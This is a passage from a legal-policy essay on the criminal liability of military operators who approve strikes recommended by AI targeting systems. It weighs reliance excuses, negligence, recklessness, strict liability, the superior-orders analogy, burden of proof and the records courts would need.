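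Lawmakers could instead use the rule to set a minimum standard of care. They could replace "not manifestly wrong" with the Australian test that Walker-Munro quotes, which is based on what the person could reasonably be expected to have known. The operator in variant B would probably lose the excuse, since a reasonable operator would have looked. But this version would protect only people who had taken reasonable care, and they are not guilty of negligence anyway.

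A written standard could still help operators know what a court will expect. The Cove points out that published Australian doctrine does not yet set one for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation. An army could require operators to check the date of the imagery, look at the live feed and find one source independent of the system. Completing these steps would be good evidence of care, and an operator would need to explain skipping any of them. Courts should not treat such a list as conclusive, because an army that wants to act quickly could require very few checks.

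### Punishing careless reliance

An offence of careless reliance would fill a gap in international law, which does not make failing to verify a target a crime in itself. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) raises the possibility of treating that failure as a way of committing the unlawful attack. Most national criminal laws allow this if the accused had a duty to prevent the result. But the prosecution would still have to prove the mental element of the attack, which a merely careless operator would usually lack.

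Recklessness must require both that the operator accepted the risk of a wrong label and that the risk was unjustifiable. Whether it was unjustifiable depends on how likely an error is, how many people it could kill, and how burdensome another check would be. Without this second requirement, the offence could cover every mistaken approval, even in variant A, because the operator knows from any score below 1 that the label may be wrong.

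Suppose an operator knows that labels like this one are wrong 9% of the time and that a false label would mean forty deaths. The expected number of wrongful deaths is 0.09 × 40, or 3.6. If a ten-minute check would reduce the error rate to 2%, that number would fall to 0.8. Skipping the check is hard to justify if the weapons will still be there in ten minutes, but much easier if fighters are about to launch them.

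Ohlin's offence would not cover operators who trusted the machine so completely that they never thought about the risk. A negligence offence would cover them, which is the main argument for going beyond recklessness. But if it applied only to operators, it would make it more likely that operators take the blame for other people's failures, a problem Bo raises. Lawmakers should therefore consider applying it also to those who set the time limit and the threshold.

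An offence limited to reliance would also fail to cover operators who wrongly distrust a system. Coco mentions Flight 655 as a case where too little trust in a computer's assessment reportedly contributed to the disaster. An offence of negligent reliance could not have applied to the crew, because their system was right and they misread it. A better rule would punish careless verification of a target, whether the operator followed the machine or overruled it.

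Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the offence requires that someone be hurt. If two operators skip the same check, and one strike hits rockets while the other hits displaced families, both operators are equally careless, but the offence as written above covers only the one who hit the families. A disciplinary offence could cover both, and would let an army act on bad habits before they killed anyone.

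### Strict liability

Strict liability would make a prosecutor's job much easier, since the operator's beliefs would not matter. It could also encourage armies to use better systems, if operators refused to work with bad ones. But it would punish people who had done nothing wrong. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, the errors are independent and no available check reveals them, even a very careful operator who approves 100 strikes has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of approving at least one wrongful strike, which would be a crime.

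Scharf and Bazzy say that Williams and Westlake base their argument on a form of joint criminal enterprise that the Yugoslavia tribunal applied in the Tadić case of 1999. It makes participants in a common criminal plan liable for further crimes that foreseeably result from it. Scharf and Bazzy answer that this is not strict liability, because a requirement of foreseeability is still a mental element. They add that the Rome Statute does not mention this form of liability, and that the tribunal for Cambodia held that in 1975 it was not part of customary law. The doctrine also fits the invented case poorly, because a targeting cell trying to destroy weapons stores has no criminal plan.

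Liability without fault is easier to defend when the consequence is compensation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) starts from the problem that an autonomous weapon might destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so that nobody is criminally liable. A tort is a wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. A state could owe compensation to the families in variant A without a court convicting a blameless operator.

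### The case for the analogy

The best argument for modelling a rule on superior orders is that soldiers must rely on one another's work. A pilot cannot interview the informer who identified a target, and an operator cannot retest the model that produced a label. If the army has told operators to trust a system for a certain task, punishing them for doing so may seem as unfair as punishing a soldier for obeying an order that looked lawful.

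Lack of time strengthens this argument, since two minutes may be too short to examine a recommendation critically. Vallini also thinks that armies would not absorb a legal rule they could not work with, and that courts that focused on the lowest ranks could make them scapegoats while more important suspects went free. Both concerns apply to operators.

The template also requires a minimum of personal judgement. An operator who sees children in the courtyard cannot rely on the score alone. This would make the human role more than a formal approval. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues that assessments under the law of war require human judgement about the particular context, and that having a human authorise a strike does not ensure it.

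The minimum is low, however. In 1983 Soviet early-warning systems reported incoming American missiles. Coco recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the response, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and did nothing. A rule about manifest errors might not have required that of him, since another officer could have believed the same screens. The rule would cover operators who ignored obvious errors, but armies that put a person in the process presumably hope for judgment closer to Petrov's.

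### The case against it

Authority to rely on a system is much weaker than a duty to obey. Vallini would excuse a soldier partly because the soldier is coerced, but an operator who may lawfully reject a recommendation is not under that coercion.

The excuse might also leave no superior for a court to try. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a principle, affirmed by states, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The excuse could leave nobody accountable, although it would not literally transfer accountability to the software, which no court would try.

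The reliance excuse would also give operators an incentive not to look further. An operator who opens the second screen may find something that makes the error manifest, and so lose the excuse. Existing law at the International Criminal Court has the same weakness, but the reliance excuse would extend it to negligence offences, which currently give operators a reason to check.

On balance, shared work and lack of time are good reasons to treat operators fairly, but a court can already consider both when it asks what a reasonable operator would have done. They do not justify excusing someone who fell below that standard. The analogy with superior orders is closest when a commander has ordered operators to follow the system, as in variant E. There the operator may be able to use the existing defence and does not need a new one.

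### Who would have to prove what

Under the Rome Statute, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the judges may not shift that burden to the accused. So an operator who claims an honest mistake does not have to prove it. Coco notes that lawyers sometimes call this claim a "failure-of-proof" defence, because it succeeds when the prosecution cannot establish the mental element. In practice the operator still needs evidence to support the claim, and the system's saved output may be the best available.

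In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried Gerhard Grumpelt, a German naval officer, for sinking two U-boats after Germany had surrendered them to the Allies. He said he had received an order to scuttle all U-boats, and that nobody had told him the order had been cancelled or what the surrender terms were. Vallini thinks the judges would have acquitted him if they had believed this. The outcome depended on which messages had reached him, and a reliable log could have shown that.

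Proving the conditions of the reliance excuse would be harder, because the armed forces hold most of the evidence. If operators had to prove that they had authority to rely on a system, an army could defeat the excuse by keeping its procedures secret. If prosecutors had to disprove that authority, the same secrecy could lead to an acquittal. A fairer rule would ask the operator only to point to some evidence of authority, then require the army to give the court its procedures, in a closed session if necessary. The prosecution would then have to disprove at least one condition.

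To prove careless reliance, prosecutors would have to show what the risk was and what the operator knew or should have known about it. Under strict liability, they would have to show only that the operator approved the strike and that the law forbade it on the true facts. Those facts could still be difficult to prove if the strike destroyed the building and each side gave a different account of what was inside.

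### The records a court would need

| Record | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| The display exactly as the operator saw it, with times | Whether the error was visible, and for how long |
| The other screens available, and which ones the operator opened | Whether the operator skipped a check |
| The sources and dates of the data | Whether the label relied on old or duplicated evidence |
| The model version, threshold and test results | How often similar recommendations had been wrong |
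| Orders, training and procedures | What the army had told operators to trust and check |
| The operator's reasons, recorded before the strike | What the operator believed at the time |

Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since an attack, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. Armies should therefore keep the old version and its data. Keeping them matters most when investigators examine the conduct of developers and commanders. To judge the operator, a court mainly needs to know what the system displayed, even if nobody can explain how it calculated the result.

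The log should preserve the exact wording shown to the operator as well as the underlying figures. An operator who saw "high confidence" had less information than one who saw 0.91, and perhaps neither knew how often the system was right. In variant F, the system might have calculated forty expected deaths but displayed only that the harm was within the legal limit. The hidden figure would be useful evidence about the system, but it would not show what the operator knew.

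Logs can show that an operator opened a screen for eight seconds, but not whether they read the date on it. Devitt's *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) suggests adding questions about responsibility to an established method of interviewing people about difficult decisions. Such interviews could reveal how engaged an operator was, and whether they felt too responsible for a technology only partly under their control. But an operator who has since learned that the strike killed families may remember the decision differently, and one who fears prosecution may refuse to answer.

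Recording reasons before a strike avoids some of these problems. Coco mentions a proposal to make operators explain fully why they approved a machine's choice of target or decided not to veto it. Nobody can write a full explanation in two minutes, and operators who had to write one for every target would soon start copying the last one. The army should therefore keep the form short, and require an equally short one when an operator rejects a target, so that the paperwork does not favour either answer.

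A rule might only need to require the operator to write down, before approving a strike, what evidence apart from the system's output shows that the target is military. The operator in variant A would have had to write that there was none.
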